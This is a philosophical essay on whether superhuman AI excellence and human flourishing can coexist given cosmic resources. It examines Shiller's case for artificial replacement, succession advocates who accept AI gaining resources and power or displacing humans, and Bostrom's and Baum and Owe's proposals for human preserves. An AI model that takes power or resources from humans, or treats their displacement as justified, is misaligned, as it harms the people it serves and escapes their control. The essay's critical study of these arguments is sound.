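# Can superintelligent excellence and human flourishing coexist in a universe of abundant resources?

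## When excellence and human survival would conflict

Whether superintelligent excellence and human flourishing can coexist is a question in value theory, the part of philosophy that studies what is good and how goods compare. Suppose artificial minds could come to surpass humans in every excellence, so that they knew more, made better art, reached harder goals and behaved more virtuously than any person. Would humans then have to disappear, or give up what they need to live well, for such minds to exist? In either case, their successors would displace them.

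The usual reason to expect a conflict is competition for resources. Minds need matter and energy, and what one mind uses up, another cannot have. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper on why evolutionary pressures may favour machines, describes a hypothetical, extremely powerful AI with a utilitarian code, which aims for the greatest total pleasure. Such a machine would want humans to be happy, but it could also conclude that they take up too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would be the most efficient way to increase the pleasure in the world. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a review of research on machine consciousness, warns that agents with a moral status above ours could acquire a legitimate and dominant claim on scarce resources, even at humanity's expense. This worry depends largely on scarcity, because a stronger claim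 need not override a weaker one when there is enough for everyone.

### Things that cannot share a world

Two things can each be possible without being possible together. The philosopher Leibniz called things compossible when they can exist in the same world, and he used the idea to explain why God had not created everything that could exist. Possible things, he wrote, "get in one another's way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Modal Metaphysics* gives a simple example. Don is the tallest man at a certain moment, and Ron is the tallest man at the same moment. Either could exist, but no world could contain both, though a world could contain two men over two metres tall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz* makes the same distinction, applying possibility to a single thing, such as a winged horse, and compossibility to a set of things.

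Are humans and superhuman minds like Don and Ron? It depends on what kind of exclusion one has in mind. Messina and Rutherford, in *Leibniz on Compossibility*, separate two ways in which scholars have understood the term. On the logical reading, two things are incompossible when a contradiction follows from supposing that both exist. On the lawful reading, they are incompossible when they do not fit together under a suitable set of general laws, though God could in principle have made both. (Messina and Rutherford reject both as readings of Leibniz, but the distinction is useful whoever is right about him.)

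A universe could contain both a mind that understands all of physics and a village of contented people without contradiction. Leibniz found it puzzling that good and positive qualities could ever exclude one another. So if superhuman excellence excludes human life, the exclusion must come from laws and quantities: how much energy thinking takes, how much energy there is, and who gets it. The one clear exception is a good that consists in being first. If part of somebody's flourishing were to be the best mathematician in the world, the conflict would be the same as Don and Ron's, and more energy would not resolve it.

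### What counts as an excellence

In philosophy, perfectionism is the view that what is good is the realization of excellence, whether or not it pleases anyone or anyone wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) reports that for the political philosopher John Rawls, perfectionism requires the maximum "achievement of human excellence in art, science and culture", while the philosopher Derek Parfit spoke of realizing "the best things in life". According to Hurka's *Perfectionism* (2021), these goods usually include knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals. Unlike a hedonist, who values understanding a proof for the pleasure in it, a perfectionist thinks the understanding is good even in someone who takes no pleasure in it.

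It matters whose excellence counts. Many perfectionists, following Aristotle, ground excellence in human nature: reasoning is good for us because the capacity for it is essential to what we are. A machine has no human nature to develop, so on this view it is unclear whether its theorems can be valued on the same scale as ours. Other perfectionists list objective goods without tying them to human nature, which makes their view easier to extend to other kinds of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a nonhumanistic perfectionism, on which great achievements in art and science have value beyond any effect on human lives. Removing the word "human" from Rawls's phrase gives something close to this doctrine. This is the version that creates the conflict with human survival, because it values the excellence of the theorems and symphonies themselves and leaves open who should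 produce them.

### The utility monster and the perfectionist monster

The best-known argument about beings with unlimited claims on resources began as an objection to utilitarianism. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains more from any resource than others lose by giving it up. If a unit of energy brings an ordinary person one unit of well-being and brings the monster a hundred, giving it to the monster raises the total by ninety-nine. Each further transfer does the same, until nobody else has anything. Everyone ends up, as Nozick put it, "sacrificed in the monster's maw", and utilitarians seem to have to approve because they count only the total.

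Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human life, though he saw that large numbers of people could produce similar results. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could become what Nozick called utility monsters, though they prefer the term "super-beneficiaries". Most of the ways they describe involve pleasure, preferences or easy copying, but one involves excellence. Many of the goods on the perfectionist's list have no obvious upper limit at the human level. A digital mind could have intellectual virtues beyond our range. It could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and an unfailing motive to act on it, whereas every adult human has had moral lapses. It might also surpass us in friendship, if friendship consists of loyalty, mutual understanding and shared history, since it could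 perhaps maintain more and deeper friendships for much longer.

Nozick's utility monster, which turns resources into more well-being than humans can, has a perfectionist counterpart that turns any resource into higher excellence than humans can. A common reply to Nozick is that the sum of happiness isn't all that matters. Perfectionists already accept this, but they still face their own version of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that, even among humans, a perfectionism based only on results could in principle require sacrificing people with little potential for achievement for the sake of people with a great deal. The gap in potential between humans and artificial minds might be far wider than any between two humans.

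### Goods that outrank other goods

Perfectionists disagree about how much the monster's achievements count against what humans lose. On the simplest view, every step in excellence has the same value, so going from 9 to 10 is worth as much as going from 99 to 100. On another view, higher steps count for more, by some finite multiplier. An extreme view, associated with Nietzsche, gives absolute weight to the excellence of a few great figures, such as Socrates or Goethe, and none to everyone else's.

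Philosophers call one good lexically superior to another if any gain in the first outweighs any loss of the second. The term comes from "lexicon", or dictionary, in which "azure" comes before "baa" because a comes before b, whatever letters follow. Rawls (1999) uses the dictionary in *A Theory of Justice* to explain how one principle can take precedence over another without exception.

Most goods are not lexically superior to others. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) describes someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen. That preference would plausibly reverse if the Copenhagen trip were long enough. If Stockholm were lexically superior, even one afternoon there would be better than a lifetime in Copenhagen.

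Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call the lexical relation strong superiority. They also define weak superiority, on which a sufficient amount of the higher good outranks any amount of the lower. Someone who thinks a civilization with great art is better than any number of pleasant lives without it may hold only the weak thesis, and can be content once there is enough great art. On the strong thesis, each additional symphony would still take priority over any number of pleasant lives.

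The strong thesis has some appeal for goods as unlike as pleasure and virtue. W. D. Ross, the British moral philosopher, thought it likely that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. The thesis is much less appealing when the goods differ only by degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, viewing a Picasso might be better than viewing a Braque, but hardly infinitely better. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if a long series of slight worsenings leads from a superior good to an inferior one, the series contains two goods, one only marginally better than the other, such that some amount of the better outranks any amount of the worse. Theorems and paintings come in many grades, so a perfectionist who ranks artificial achievement lexically above human achievement has to explain how some amount of one achievement could outrank any amount of another that is only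 marginally worse.

### Four conditions for a conflict

The prospect of superhuman minds would give someone a reason to remove humans only if four conditions all held.

1. Excellence needs resources that humans also need.
2. Those resources are in limited supply.
3. More resources keep adding excellence, up to the last unit.
4. The added excellence outranks what humans lose.

Some notation shows how the four conditions fit together. Let R stand for the resources within reach, h for the part that humans need, and E(r) for the excellence that superhuman minds can make out of an amount r. If humans stay, those minds have R − h to work with. Removing humans therefore raises excellence by E(R) − E(R − h), and the argument for displacement works only if this difference outweighs everything that humans lose. The difference is zero if excellence draws on nothing that humans use, or if E stops rising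 before r reaches R − h. It is also zero if the supply is endless, since taking h from an endless supply leaves an endless supply. On a lexical view, any gain in excellence outweighs the human loss, so the fourth condition follows from the other three.

The cases that follow test these conditions. None of the four is safe to assume, though some look sturdier than others.

Excellence and human survival could conflict over resources. Spinoza held that the most important goods, including understanding, are non-competitive, because one person's understanding does not impede another's and may even advance it. Once one mind has proved a theorem, every other mind can learn it. But finding the proof takes energy, and a superhuman mind might use a lot of it, so Spinoza's point seems to hold better for sharing knowledge than for producing it.

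Rawls remarks almost in passing that "unless there are bountiful resources", a perfectionist might get the greatest sum of value by giving very unequal rights and opportunities to a favoured few. He had human societies in mind, but Shulman and Bostrom attach a similar condition to their argument about digital minds. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support a hundred and twenty times as much life. They take this as a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds "in a situation of scarcity". A civilization that can reach other stars might avoid such scarcity, at least for a very long time.

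Rawls sees little reason to expect each further unit of resources to do less for excellence than the one before. What a society spends on its most talented members may go on contributing as much as before, or more, indefinitely. Even if returns diminished until using the last star yielded only one minor theorem, more resources would still add to excellence. The gain would reach zero only if there were nothing left to know or make.

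Rawls notes that a lexical order works only if the earlier principles set definite requirements that someone can meet, because otherwise the later ones never come into play. "Maximize excellence" has no stopping point unless excellence has a ceiling, so human needs ranked after it might never be addressed. "Give humans what they need to live well" does have a stopping point, provided those needs do not grow without end, so ranking it first would leave everything beyond those needs available for excellence.

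### Can, ought and would

Writers on this subject often confuse three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether humans and superhuman minds can both exist, which depends on logic, physics and quantities. The second is whether both should exist, which depends on what is good and what anyone is morally allowed to do to bring it about. The third is whether both would exist if superhuman minds had the power to decide, which depends on what those minds would want. The size of the universe would not protect humans from a mind with no interest in them, which might use up the Earth even with billions of empty stars in reach.

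A world without humans might contain more excellence, but it could still be wrong to kill anyone to bring it about. Some perfectionists build this limit into their theory as a duty to respect each person's capacity for excellence, while others treat perfection as one of several principles to balance. Such limits deal well with killing but give less guidance on how to divide matter and energy that nobody yet owns. This is why Shulman and Bostrom think the utility monster is a problem for non-utilitarians too. Even if nobody's rights were violated, the newcomers' stronger claims could shrink the share of resources that humans could justify taking.

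*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers what would happen if there were an objectively true morality that consisted in maximizing pleasure, and a superintelligent AI discovered it and acted on it. Human brains are far from the best way to get pleasure out of matter, so the AI would have strong moral reasons to put that matter to better use, and we would all die. If the AI would not necessarily follow the true morality of its own accord, its designers might be able to give it whatever values they chose. They would then have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe, but only if the two exclude each other, which depends on the four conditions.

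A machine's values could also keep it from killing humans without leading it to do them much good. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* considers AIs with a moral code like Kant's, which would have a duty not to lie to humans or kill them but would not necessarily care whether they flourished. Humans might survive alongside such machines and still lose much of what they need to live well.

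## Shiller's argument for replacing humanity with better artificial lives

According to *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a philosophical commentary, the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested in 1988 that humans should make way for artificial minds, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested the same in 1994. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) turned this idea into an argument with explicit premises. It concludes that once people can make artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, humanity should arrange its own extinction so that those creatures can have the resources we use.

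Shiller compares lives by their well-being, meaning how good they are for those who live them. But the better lives he describes also contain much that a perfectionist would value. He imagines artificial creatures who write novels about self-doubt, think about the basic structure of reality and appreciate the beauty of theorems. A perfectionist could make most of the same argument by replacing well-being with excellence.

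### The steps of the argument

The reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish.
2. They will be able to leave out the vices and weaknesses that afflict human beings.
3. Artificial creatures could therefore have much better lives than humans, and use resources more efficiently.
4. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make the lives of future generations much better, we should make it, even when this changes who those generations are.
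5. Resources are finite, and whatever sustains humans could do more good by sustaining artificial creatures.
6. Humanity could die out at little cost to the people then alive.
7. So humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave its resources to artificial creatures.

Shiller assumes that artificial minds could be conscious and defends this only briefly, in a note. Artificial versions of neurons already reproduce some of what neurons do. If interactions between neurons control everything we do, and artificial parts can reproduce those interactions, then we could build creatures that act just as we do. We would then have much the same grounds for thinking they have experiences as we do for other animals. Shiller concedes that it is very reasonable to doubt that artificial minds could be conscious, and especially that we could ever know we had made one that was. But he thinks someone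 who relies on that doubt hasn't answered the moral question and might have to face it later.

Shiller also assumes that designers could leave out our defects fairly easily. Evolution shaped human bodies and minds for survival, which is why we age, want things we cannot have, and treat one another cruelly. An intelligent being need not have any of these traits. His claim is about what designers could do, and it doesn't follow that they would.

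### From not harming the future to benefiting it

Shiller calls the fourth step the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it using the less demanding Future Nonmaleficence Principle, under which we should not improve our own well-being when doing so would harm future generations far more than it helps us. Most people accept something like this, since they think it would be wrong, for instance, to keep heating the planet for economic gain.

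Both principles apply even when our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a wasteful policy leads to a poorer population in two hundred years, and under a better policy different people would have been born instead. If the poorer people's lives are worth living, the wasteful policy has not made them worse off, but most of us still think it is wrong.

Shiller is generally suspicious of the distinction between doing and allowing, which someone might use to accept a duty not to harm future generations while rejecting a duty to benefit them. On this view, making their lives worse is something we do, while failing to make their lives better only allows something to happen. Shiller thinks the distinction gets its appeal from the one between what we intend and what we only foresee, and neither of his principles mentions intentions.

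Another possibility is that lowering well-being is wrong while failing to raise it is not. But when our choices determine who will exist, we cannot lower any particular person's well-being, only choose between different populations with higher or lower levels of it. A duty not to lower well-being then amounts to a duty to choose the population with the higher level. A critic might answer that we must only avoid pushing the future below the course it is already on. Shiller replies that such a course is hard to identify when the future depends so heavily on what we choose.

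He adds that large policies usually have both good and bad effects in the far future, so if only the bad ones counted, we could hardly do anything. This seems to prove less than he needs, because someone could let benefits cancel out harms without thinking that benefits alone give us a reason to make sacrifices. Replacing humanity would be a sacrifice for the sake of benefits alone.

### An extinction without force

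Under Shiller's proposal, humanity would end because people had artificial children instead of biological ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the one before. He does not propose killing anyone or ask anyone to commit suicide, and he rejects forcing the change on people who oppose it. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial descendants.

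He also leaves open how strong the duty is. People may have a right to decide what kind of children to have, and a species that declined to replace itself might do nothing wrong, but replacement would be the "good and decent thing" to do. In a note, he says it is about equally plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals and free still more resources. He allows that readers might treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

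These limits leave more room for coexistence than the word "extinction" suggests. If nobody may force the change on anyone and everybody may have biological children, humanity will last as long as enough people want it to.

### Three objections

Shiller considers the objection that imperfection makes human lives better. Achievements may need real obstacles and a real chance of failure, so a creature that got everything it wanted might be happy but have a meaningless life. He agrees that obstacles can add value, but he thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have just the right amount of misery. Nobody teaches their children to manage money badly so that financial security will mean more when the children eventually reach it. Designers could also give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are worth having, including mortality, gambling problems and neurotic insecurities in love.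 This reply is fairly strong against anyone who thinks that struggle is good for the one who struggles, because an artificial creature could struggle too.

A more hopeful objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Medicine might cure our diseases and delay death, and genetic changes might make us less cruel. Shiller expects that building good lives from scratch would be easier than repairing bodies and minds that nobody designed for easy repair. Our traits come from complicated interactions between genes and environment, so removing one defect could create larger problems.

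Even if the repairs succeeded and human lives became as good as artificial ones, Shiller would still favour replacement. Human bodies need food, and growing it already takes up a large part of the Earth's surface. People also want space and property. If artificial creatures needed far less, our present resources would go much further without us. At this point he has given up the claim that artificial lives are better, and his whole case for replacing humans rests on their using more of scarce resources.

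The last objection appeals to diversity. We preserve gorillas and blue whales even though their lives may be less valuable than ours, so perhaps artificial minds should preserve us for the same reason. Shiller answers that humans are quite similar to one another, and that designers could produce a far greater variety of artificial creatures with the same resources. He adds that people who value natural diversity should consider how much of it humans have destroyed, and that it might be unfair to create people with worse lives just to make the world more varied.

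### A token number of humans

Shiller considers coexistence only at the end of his reply about diversity. He says it would fit the spirit of his proposal to keep "a token number of human beings around in small communities". He thinks that if the survival of a species has value in itself, a small number of its members secures nearly all of that value, so most resources could still go to artificial creatures. This is hard to reconcile with his worry about fairness, because if it is unfair to create people with worse lives for the sake of diversity, it is also unfair to do so in a small community.

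A token number of people would have to be large enough to avoid dying out from lack of genetic diversity. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, a study of how philosophers judge human extinction, gives a range for this minimum of about 150 to 40,000 people. That would be a tiny part of one planet's population, but in a civilization with billions of planets, so would everyone now alive. Shiller considers only a single planet and gives no other reason to measure the token number against one planet's population.

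### One planet or many

Shiller recommends human extinction in his paper's abstract so that "our planet's resources" can go to artificial creatures with better lives. In the main argument, he observes that our resources are finite, listing effort, land, energy and raw materials. He promises a utopia on Earth in the conclusion. He does not discuss what would happen if artificial creatures lived elsewhere.

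Suppose a planet full of humans has a value of 1, and artificial lives are ten times as good per unit of resource, so a planet full of them has a value of 10. If the Earth is the only planet in use, replacing humans raises the total from 1 to 10. If artificial minds already fill N other planets, the total is 10N + 1 with humans on Earth and 10N + 10 without them. Replacing humans always adds 9, but the proportional gain is 9 / (10N + 1), which falls quickly as N grows.

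| Other planets full of artificial minds | Total with humans on Earth | Total after replacement | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 900% |
| 1 | 11 | 20 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 10,001 | 10,010 | 0.09% |
| 10 billion | 100,000,000,001 | 100,000,000,010 | 0.000000009% |

The Future Beneficence Principle applies when we can *greatly* improve the well-being of future generations. On a single crowded planet, a tenfold increase clearly qualifies. If ten billion other planets were already full, replacing the humans on Earth would raise the total by less than one part in ten billion. It is hard to call this a great improvement, although the absolute gain is still 9. The same objection arises against proposals to reserve a region of space for humans. Ten billion planets may be a low figure. Torres cites an estimate that the Milky Way alone could hold 10⁴⁵ digital people per century, if they ran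 on planet-sized computers powered by stars.

Shiller could fairly reply that nobody has settled another planet yet, and that artificial creatures might have only the Earth for centuries. But that shortage might be temporary, and if humanity went extinct to relieve it, people could not come back once there were other planets to live on.

The analogy with choosing children has a similar weakness. Shiller compares his proposal to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which says that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. Shiller prefers his own principle because it also counts every later generation. But Savulescu's parents have to choose because they will have only one of the possible children. If there is room for both human and artificial children, having artificial children is no reason to stop having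 human ones.

### Extinction with successors and without them

Torres separates the process of dying out, which they call Going Extinct, from the condition that follows, Being Extinct. Nearly everyone thinks Going Extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. Philosophers disagree about the value of Being Extinct itself, and Torres sorts their views into three groups.

Equivalence views hold that Being Extinct adds nothing bad beyond how extinction happens, so there would be nothing bad about humanity ending because everyone freely chose not to have children. Further-loss views hold that extinction is also bad because it prevents future goods, such as happy lives, art, or a finished theory of the universe. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

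Torres does not discuss Shiller, but Shiller's thesis looks like a form of pro-extinctionism, since he thinks the world would be better without humans once artificial creatures could use our resources. His reasons differ from those of the best-known pro-extinctionists. The philosopher David Benatar thinks that nobody benefits from being born, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants people to stop having children for the sake of the biosphere. Shiller wants the future to be full of lives, and he would have artificial creatures replace us because he thinks they could live better.

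His classification also depends on what "human" means. Torres quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use the word for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. In this broad sense, Shiller's proposal would not make humanity extinct, and many further-loss theorists might welcome it. Someone who regrets the art and science that an empty world would lack has less to regret if artificial successors make more of both. Someone planning for the end of *Homo sapiens* can therefore still agree with others that we must prevent human extinction.

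Equivalence theorists would not object to a voluntary extinction, but they would not see the absence of humans as a goal. They might also question the sixth step, that extinction would require little sacrifice from the last generations. Torres reports the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that people who knew humanity was about to end would often become despondent and stop caring about much of what gives their lives value. Artificial successors might soften this, since they could still finish the research and play the music. But it is hard to predict whether the last humans would find that consoling, and Shiller's principle requires their sacrifice to be small.

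### Advocates of succession since 2025

Some technologists now argue that AI should take over from humanity, or that we should accept it if it does. It is unclear how many hold this view. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reported on an invitation-only symposium in September 2025, attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and concluded that the view was not fringe. A *Wall Street Journal* essay from the same autumn, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, called it "a niche position" with influential believers. Both could be right, since a symposium on replacing humanity would attract supporters of the idea. Some supporters accept that humans may disappear, while others only want humans to stop being in charge.

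Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking succession is inevitable: no government or organization can impose a single view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will "gain resources and power".

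Sutton encouraged people to feel proud of this as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, after dust, stars and life. But his four steps don't require humans to disappear. He allowed that the successors might be augmented humans, and he wanted any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". He also pointed out that most people already have little influence over who controls nation states or atom bombs.

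Elsewhere he has been readier to accept our disappearance. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes his earlier statements that "we should not resist succession" and that AI "could displace us from existence". In a 2015 talk he imagined that AI killed everyone, and asked whether it was "so bad" that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that in autumn 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* there was nothing "sacred" about humans. If we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". So he accepts human extinction on the condition that we are holding the universe back, and that condition is much harder to meet if we occupy one planet among billions.

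Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organized the September 2025 symposium, argues that advanced AI should aim to create a "worthy successor". According to a *WIRED* report quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". His podcast is also about posthuman intelligences that, as he writes in *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". These claims are about who should be in charge, and humans could still live under a wise successor as children live under their parents.

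His other remarks do more to lower the importance of humans, but they don't require humans to vanish. He has described the successor as having more moral value "than all of humanity", according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. Vox reports that at the symposium he mocked the idea of tying our moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes". Someone can agree that humans should not be the only beings who matter, or the most important, and still want them to have a place to live.

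A researcher from a major AI company, whom Vox met at drinks after the symposium but could not name, went further. He thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." Even he did not say that humans had to go, whereas Shiller gives a reason to bring about their extinction.

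Losing control may still lead to losing everything else. Sutton is right that most people have never controlled the states they live in, and many have lived well. But their rulers were human and needed other humans to grow food, pay taxes and fight. Artificial successors might need nothing from us, and if Sutton's fourth step is correct, they would also be the ones acquiring the resources.

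## Reserving a region of space for humans: Bostrom's galaxy and the Earth-Cosmos Binary

Shiller compared his token number of humans with the resources of a single planet. Other philosophers have compared humanity's needs with everything a spacefaring civilization could reach, and have proposed reserving a region where humans would go on living while something more valuable filled the rest. They rely on the small-share argument that a tiny part of the reachable resources would sustain humanity, so leaving that part to humans would sacrifice almost no excellence.

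### Bostrom's galaxy

Nick Bostrom proposed reserving a region of space for humans in *Superintelligence* (2014). One goal he considered giving a superintelligent AI was to work out what is objectively right and do it. If maximizing pleasure turned out to be right, the AI might turn the accessible universe, including us, into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

In the blog post *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes a compromise that Bostrom suggested. The AI would turn almost the entire accessible universe, including a hundred billion other galaxies, into hedonium, matter arranged to maximize pleasure, but would leave "a small preserve, say the Milky Way". There, humans and other animals could survive and build "wonderful civilizations that could last for billions of years", and perhaps develop into "beatific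 posthuman spirits". Compared with converting everything, the AI would bring about a good nearly as great "in fractional terms", and humans would give up far less.

The same reasoning applies to excellence as to pleasure. A perfectionist could fill all but one of the hundred billion galaxies with mathematicians and composers of superhuman ability and leave the last for humans. Even one galaxy would be a generous reserve. The Milky Way has around 200 billion stars, according to the figure used in *A Map of the Universe*, or about 25 for each person now alive.

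Bostrom prefers to keep the galaxy as a preserve, but he admitted that this is wrong if the hedonistic theory is true, because a better act was available. Anyone who would keep it anyway does not put acting morally above everything else. Bostrom thought such a person could still place great weight on morality, but Häggström denies this.

### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) turned the idea of a preserve into a general proposal. Both worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilization. Baum later published a version under his name alone in the journal *Futures* in April 2026, which he describes as "a rough proposal" in *Publications*, the list of papers on his website.

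The thought experiment begins with a genie that will grant humanity exactly one wish. The genie can do anything the laws of physics allow, such as sending spacecraft to distant planets or taking planets apart to build swarms of machines around their stars. But it cannot reason about morality, so people cannot tell it to do whatever is good and leave it to work out the details. They could tell it to maximize welfare, but it might then turn their own bodies into something better at producing welfare.

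Baum and Owe call this kind of change radical optimization, which means thoroughly rearranging something to meet some criterion, such as happiness or a combination of values, as well as possible. It leads to what they call the Difficult Question, which is whether to replace humans with something superior in every morally relevant respect if all humans would die as a result. They cite Shiller's argument for replacement. They also report the opposing intuitions that humanity is good despite its flaws, and that it would be unfair to ask people to cause their own deaths and those of everyone they care about.

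Under the Earth-Cosmos Binary, humanity would preserve Earth and some region around it for humans and other life from Earth, and would radically optimize the rest of the accessible cosmos. This leaves open where to draw the boundary, what to optimize for outside it, and what to do inside it. Bostrom's proposal is one version, which draws the boundary at the edge of the galaxy and optimizes for pleasure beyond it.

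Baum and Owe trace the idea back through science fiction and futurism. In 1988, Hans Moravec suggested that humans make way for artificial minds, but ten years later he suggested that superior beings pursue their goals away from Earth and leave it to ordinary humans. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), the AIs instead take Earth and the inner solar system, and humans move further out. A preserve can sustain humans anywhere they can live, although losing Earth would be a serious loss in itself.

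### A compromise or an optimum

Their main argument is that the binary is a moral compromise in which neither side gives up much. Optimizers would lose one solar system, or at most one galaxy. Humans would lose the chance to expand beyond the boundary, but they have hardly begun to do so. Only five probes have set out for interstellar space: the two Voyagers, Pioneer 10, Pioneer 11 and New Horizons. The binary might also restrict future space missions and astronomy, but life on Earth could otherwise continue much as before, perhaps helped by the new technology.

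Baum and Owe also suggest that the binary might be the best arrangement, with no need for compromise. Preserving something as it is and turning it into something better may both have value, but nobody can do both to the same thing. Preservation might be worth more on Earth, with its living things and long history, while improvement would probably be worth more on a dead planet.

These two arguments support different boundaries. The compromise works because the cosmos is so large, and it allows a preserve of any size that remains a small share of the whole. The optimality argument compares values place by place, so it would still apply if Earth and Mars were the only planets. But it requires the much stronger claim that Earth is worth more as it is than the best thing anyone could make from the same matter and energy. It also gives little support to a galaxy-sized preserve. As far as anyone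 knows, most of the Milky Way is as lifeless as the places the optimizers would be allowed to rebuild, so Bostrom's version has to rely on the compromise.

(They also defend the binary as a hedge against moral uncertainty and as a way to avoid a war over the cosmos.)

### Objections to the binary

A committed optimizer will object to making an exception for Earth. If it would be better to turn a desert into a forest than to preserve the desert, it might also be better to turn Earth into something else, and someone who wants the greatest possible value has no reason to stop slightly short of it. Baum and Owe accept the logic of this objection. They think it is wrong to favour a species merely for being that species, and they concede that the binary falls short of the best outcome by the optimizer's standard. They still find the case for the binary compelling, but they say they cannot definitively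 reject the objection.

Others object from the opposite side and would leave the whole cosmos in its natural state. Baum and Owe reply that it is almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet would be good, and that making dead planets more like Earth would clearly be good.

A third objection is that separating humans from superior minds is a mistake. Humans might do better living alongside minds that could help with their problems, and those minds might enjoy having humans around, if only as pets or historical specimens. Baum and Owe doubt that Earth could survive such mixing in anything like its present form, and they think beings who enjoyed humans as pets might enjoy a whole planet of wildlife even more. They do allow the boundary between Earth and the rest of the cosmos to blur somewhat. Their reply is strongest for people who want Earth to stay roughly as it is, but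 people who mainly want humans to live well might happily accept a lot of change if it brought them companionship and better medicine.

The most technical objection concerns infinite value. If the future has any chance of containing infinite value, then adding or subtracting a finite amount makes no difference, because infinity plus any finite number is still infinity. The binary would then be no better than any alternative that also had some chance of infinite value. Baum and Owe note that current physics suggests infinite value may be impossible, and they leave the mathematics to others. But even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't support displacing humans, since that wouldn't add any value either.

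A finite total seems more likely anyway. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that the expansion of space will eventually prevent any structure with a radius greater than about 17.3 billion light years from holding together. This seems to rule out schemes for endless computation that need ever larger structures.

Baum and Owe also describe a problem for supporters of replacement. An AI spreading outwards from Earth might learn better methods of optimization. The regions it rebuilt first would then be out of date, and it would have to decide whether to replace them, and perhaps itself. Baum and Owe suggest leaving the old regions alone and using the new methods further out, which would produce a series of rings around Earth. If it were always right to replace what exists with something better, artificial successors would be no safer than humans, and each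 design would be replaced until one could not be improved.

Baum and Owe also imagine preserves around other inhabited planets. They call the result Indigenous Cosmic Cheese, because the optimized region would be full of holes. By the figures below, even a trillion preserves, each the size of our solar system, would take up only about a hundred-millionth of the reachable resources.

### How much a preserve would take

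Bostrom's figure of a hundred billion galaxies looks like a count of the galaxies we can observe. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that about 170 billion bright galaxies have formed within the observable universe. But we can see many galaxies that we could never reach. The light we see from the most distant galaxies left them billions of years ago, and the expansion of space has since carried many of them too far away for anything we send to catch up.

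Ord uses the term "affectable universe" for the part of the universe we can still influence. Its radius is about 16.5 billion light years, compared with 46.4 billion for the observable universe. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, and (16.5 / 46.4)³ is about 0.045, so fewer than one in twenty of the galaxies we can see are within reach. Ord estimates that there are about 20 billion reachable galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Bostrom's number of galaxies was five times as large, so each galaxy is five times as large a share as he supposed. This barely affects Bostrom's argument, since a twenty-billionth is still a very small share.

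Energy gives a better measure than counting galaxies, because galaxies differ so much in size. Ord puts the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the Milky Way's at 4 × 10³⁷ and that of the affectable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶. Humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, so the Sun gives out about 33 trillion times as much power as we use. (Most of this misses the Earth; whether an AI would leave us the small part that doesn't is a separate question.)

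By this measure, the Milky Way makes up a billionth of the reachable total. That is about twenty times its share by number of galaxies, which implies the average reachable galaxy is much fainter than ours. The larger figure is less favourable to the preserve, so it is safer to use.

The share also depends on how fast spacecraft can travel. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach a tenth as far, and so only a thousandth of the volume. Ships that let the expansion of space slow them down, instead of carrying fuel to brake, might reach only half as far, and so an eighth of the volume.

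| What artificial minds can use | Share taken by one solar system | Share taken by the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|
| Our solar system | Everything | – |
| The Milky Way | 1 in 100 billion | Everything |
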